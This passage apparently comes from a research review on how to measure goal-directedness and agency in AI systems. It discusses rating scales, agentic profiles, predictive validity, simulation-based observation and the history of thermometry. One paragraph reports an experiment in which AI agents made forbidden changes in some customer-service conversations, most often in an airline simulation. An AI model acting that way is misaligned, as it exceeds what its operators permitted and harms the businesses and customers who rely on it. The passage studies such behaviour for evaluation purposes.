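| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Presgraves did all the grading and also developed Airi, a companion program. Airi's grade draws on about 11 months of interaction, while the other grades come mostly from public documents and observed product behaviour. Presgraves acknowledges the conflict of interest and says that nobody knows whether other raters would agree.

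Airi's score also depends on how one interprets the timer that wakes the program. Presgraves argues that the timer only supplies computing time, and that Airi's internal state determines what it does with that time. Someone who instead considers the activity scheduled would lower six of Airi's seven idle grades from 4 to 2. The idle average would then fall from 3.86 to 2.14, not far above Hermes Agent's. Kagan and colleagues' Class III test has a similar weakness, because its result depends on what the modeller counts as a rule and what as a state.

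Acting without being asked is different from pursuing a goal. A program that started on its own and printed random numbers would be acting unprompted without aiming at anything. A coding assistant may overcome one obstacle after another to finish a job, then do nothing until the next request. Presgraves recommends treating the scale as a structured description for now, not as a validated instrument.

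### Naming the definition and the frame

Researchers can attach a definition and a frame to every claim. For example, the first researcher could replace "The travel assistant is goal-directed" with "In 100 requests on an unchanged booking site, the hypothesis that this assistant minimises price predicted every booking." Her colleague could fully accept the second statement. The first researcher would also need to say which variables she used, whether the assistant kept notes between sessions and what effort setting it ran on, because each of these can change the score.

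This removes the contradiction between the two researchers, but it makes the claim much narrower. A company deciding whether to trust the assistant with its travel budget has to work out for itself whether the result is relevant. Researchers could also pick a definition that suits the answer they want. For example, any system that never acts at random can get the maximum MEG score if the utility function is allowed to reward its exact actions. So researchers should choose the definition and the variables before they see the scores, then report how the scores change under other reasonable choices. Presgraves does something similar for Airi's goal-formation grade by recording how far it would fall if a rater counted the timer as a schedule.

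### A profile instead of a score

In August 2026, a Google DeepMind team proposed in *Nature* that people describe AI agents with a profile. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), explains that these *Agentic Profiles* have four dimensions:

- *Autonomy* is how far a system can act without human instruction or control, from none (A.0) to full autonomy in any situation (A.5).
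- *Efficacy* is how much the system can affect its surroundings. It combines the degree of control with the kind of environment, so moderate control over physical things may count as much as a high degree of control over a simulation.
- *Goal complexity* runs from no goals (GC.0) to the ability to form goals and interpret vague instructions without limit (GC.5).
- *Generality* is the range of tasks and roles the system can handle, from none (G.0) to everything people can do mentally (G.5).

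The profile describes very different systems without putting them in a single ranking. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but less general. A Waymo self-driving car is less general than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, but it acts directly on the physical world. A system that managed the world's air traffic might have very complex goals in a single field, while a simple household assistant might have easy goals in many fields.

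A profile that rates autonomy and generality separately is more useful to regulators than a single number, because the dimensions call for different precautions. A highly autonomous system may need an emergency stop, while a very general one may need oversight that covers several industries. People who disagree only about the word "agent" can also still agree on a system's profile.

The goal-complexity scale doesn't deal with disagreements about what a goal is. To give a thermostat GC.0, a rater has to decide that it has no goals, and Dennett would disagree. The scale also measures how complicated a system's goals can be, not how strongly it pursues them, so a model that could plan a month-long project but gave up at the first difficulty might still get a high grade.

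凤凰网 reports that the framework has no working quantitative measures yet and that nobody has validated its levels. Campbell and Fiske would also want evidence that the dimensions are separate. According to the report, giving a language model tools raises its autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity together. If these dimensions rose and fell together in most systems, three of the four scores would provide mostly the same information. The loss-of-control assessment doesn't provide evidence that they are separate, because it mentions the same four dimensions when it introduces agency but gives each study a single set of grades for agency as a whole.

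### Judging a score by what it predicts

Researchers can also check whether a score is useful without settling what it measures. They could score ten models for goal-directedness, publish the scores, and then give each model a task in which the obvious route stops working halfway through. If the models with higher scores look for another route more often, the score helps predict how a model responds to an obstacle, which people may need to know before they rely on the model.

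The comparison must include ability, since more capable models will probably find more routes. Suppose a ranking by general ability already correctly predicts which model is more persistent in 80% of pairs. If adding the goal-directedness score doesn't raise that figure, the score adds nothing to the prediction. Ten models give only 45 pairs, and each model appears in nine of them, so a small improvement could easily be luck. GD ranked models in much the same order as two tests of persistence did, but all of these tests used blocks and the same models. A stronger test would use unrelated tasks chosen by someone else.

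Prediction has limits as a standard. Bellot and colleagues showed that a score based on the right goal can still predict badly if nobody knows what the system believes. Researchers also have to decide which later behaviour to predict, and the two who tested the travel assistant would probably choose differently. But they could still agree on whether a given forecast came true, even though they can't agree on whether the assistant has a goal.

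### Watching without attributing goals

Rajcic and Søgaard would watch AI agents in realistic simulations instead of attributing goals to them. They compare this to training pilots in a simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody.

Their motivation comes partly from a study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found cells in mice that track progress through a task instead of representing a particular goal. An animal might therefore behave in a goal-directed way without any internal state that stands for its goal. If AI agents work similarly, people who look for such a state may find nothing even though the agents' behaviour is highly organised. This is a reason to study the behaviour directly, though cells that track progress could also count as part of a goal on a broader definition.

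In Im's experiment, agents made forbidden changes in 60 of the 540 conversations without extra safeguards, or 11.1%. An airline could act on that figure without knowing whether the agents wanted to please customers or had simply learned to comply. But the rate was 19.3% in the airline simulation and 0.8% in the shop, perhaps because the shop's tasks rarely required a refusal. Someone who observed only the shop would have judged the agents much safer than they were in the airline simulation.

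People usually attribute goals in order to predict behaviour in situations they haven't observed. A record of what happened in the shop isn't enough to predict what would happen at the airline. An observer also needs some account of what carries over, and a goal is one kind of account.

Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge a related difficulty, *link uncertainty*, which is doubt about how well a simulation represents the real thing. Caban describes an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues measured part of this uncertainty by comparing simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations also underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that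 the way people use AI agents keeps changing, so a realistic simulation may not stay realistic.

### Thermometers without a true temperature

Cronbach and Meehl used the thermometer to show that a good instrument can develop from poor initial judgements, but they passed quickly over the hardest step. The philosopher Hasok Chang examines that step in his book *Inventing Temperature*. Experimenters marked a thermometer at 0 where water froze and 100 where it boiled, then divided the space between evenly. But different liquids don't expand at the same rate. In NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, thermometers at the same temperature read 50 with mercury, 44 with alcohol and 26 with water.

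To find out which thermometer liquid gave correct readings, experimenters had to know how each liquid's volume depended on temperature, but they couldn't learn that without a thermometer they already trusted. Researchers who want to infer goals from behaviour face the same problem, because they need to know how behaviour depends on goals. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* argues that psychology has progressed slowly partly because psychologists haven't confronted this problem.

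In the 18th century, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which thermometer liquid was most accurate by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he thought must produce a temperature exactly halfway between them. On a scale of 80 degrees, the thermometers should have read 40. Mercury came closest, at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7. But the test persuaded only people who shared De Luc's assumption that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton, who had a different theory of heat, rejected that assumption.

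In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when their makers varied the details, which he could do without knowing the true temperature. When an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in one kind of glass read 360.5°C and mercury in another read 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, so Regnault chose air for high temperatures. Granados Mateo stresses in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had shown only that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, not that they were correct.

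Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers to correct for a small amount of air in the connecting tubes. The correction was so small that the mercury thermometers' faults didn't matter much. Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, which may then correct the first. Lord Kelvin later defined temperature through the theory of heat engines and revised the definition as that theory changed. His experiments with James Joule then helped connect the definition to real gas thermometers.

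Researchers could already apply a test like Regnault's to measures of goal-directedness. They would vary only what a measure's own definition treats as irrelevant and check whether the scores stayed the same. For GD, two teams could split the same task into different subtasks. For MEG with an unknown utility function, the teams could use the same variables but train separate networks to search for the best function. If the scores diverged, the measure would need repair whichever definition of a goal turned out to be right.

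Passing a consistency test wouldn't be enough, however. Thermometers that were all stuck at 20 degrees would agree perfectly, much as Im's judge agreed with itself. Regnault could rely on consistency because he already knew that his instruments responded to heat.

### Where the comparison may fail

Different kinds of thermometer gave different readings, but apart from exceptions such as water near its freezing point, they all read higher in the hotter of two baths. Regnault had to choose between instruments that differed by a few degrees. Two measures of goal-directedness, however, can place the same system at opposite ends of the scale, as MEG and GD do with the mouse that always flees from cheese.

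Regnault's test also assumes that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation. If agency depends on the frame, this assumption holds only once everyone has chosen the same frame. And if "goal-directedness" covers several properties, several measures might each pass the test and still disagree. Likewise, according to NYU's notes, Regnault would have had no clear winner if several types of thermometer had passed, or if none had.

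Thermometry also had fixed points, though they were hard to establish. In 1776, the best thermometers still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. After De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Granados Mateo explains that scientists got a dependable fixed point by using steam at a standard pressure instead. For goal-directedness, a rock might serve as zero. It is hard to think of an upper point that every laboratory could reproduce and that Dennett, Davidson, and Barandiaran and colleagues would all accept.

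Scientists eventually standardised the meaning of "temperature", and few people had a reason to object. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues that the meaning of "quality of life" can't be standardised in this way. Goal-directedness may resemble temperature for an engineer who only wants to predict a system's behaviour. It may be more like quality of life when people use it to decide who is to blame for harm or whose interests count, because they then have a stake in the definition.

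A developer who knows how researchers calculate a model's goal-directedness score can raise or lower it through training, perhaps without changing the behaviour the score was supposed to predict. A measure that passed every test on one generation of models would therefore need testing again on the next.
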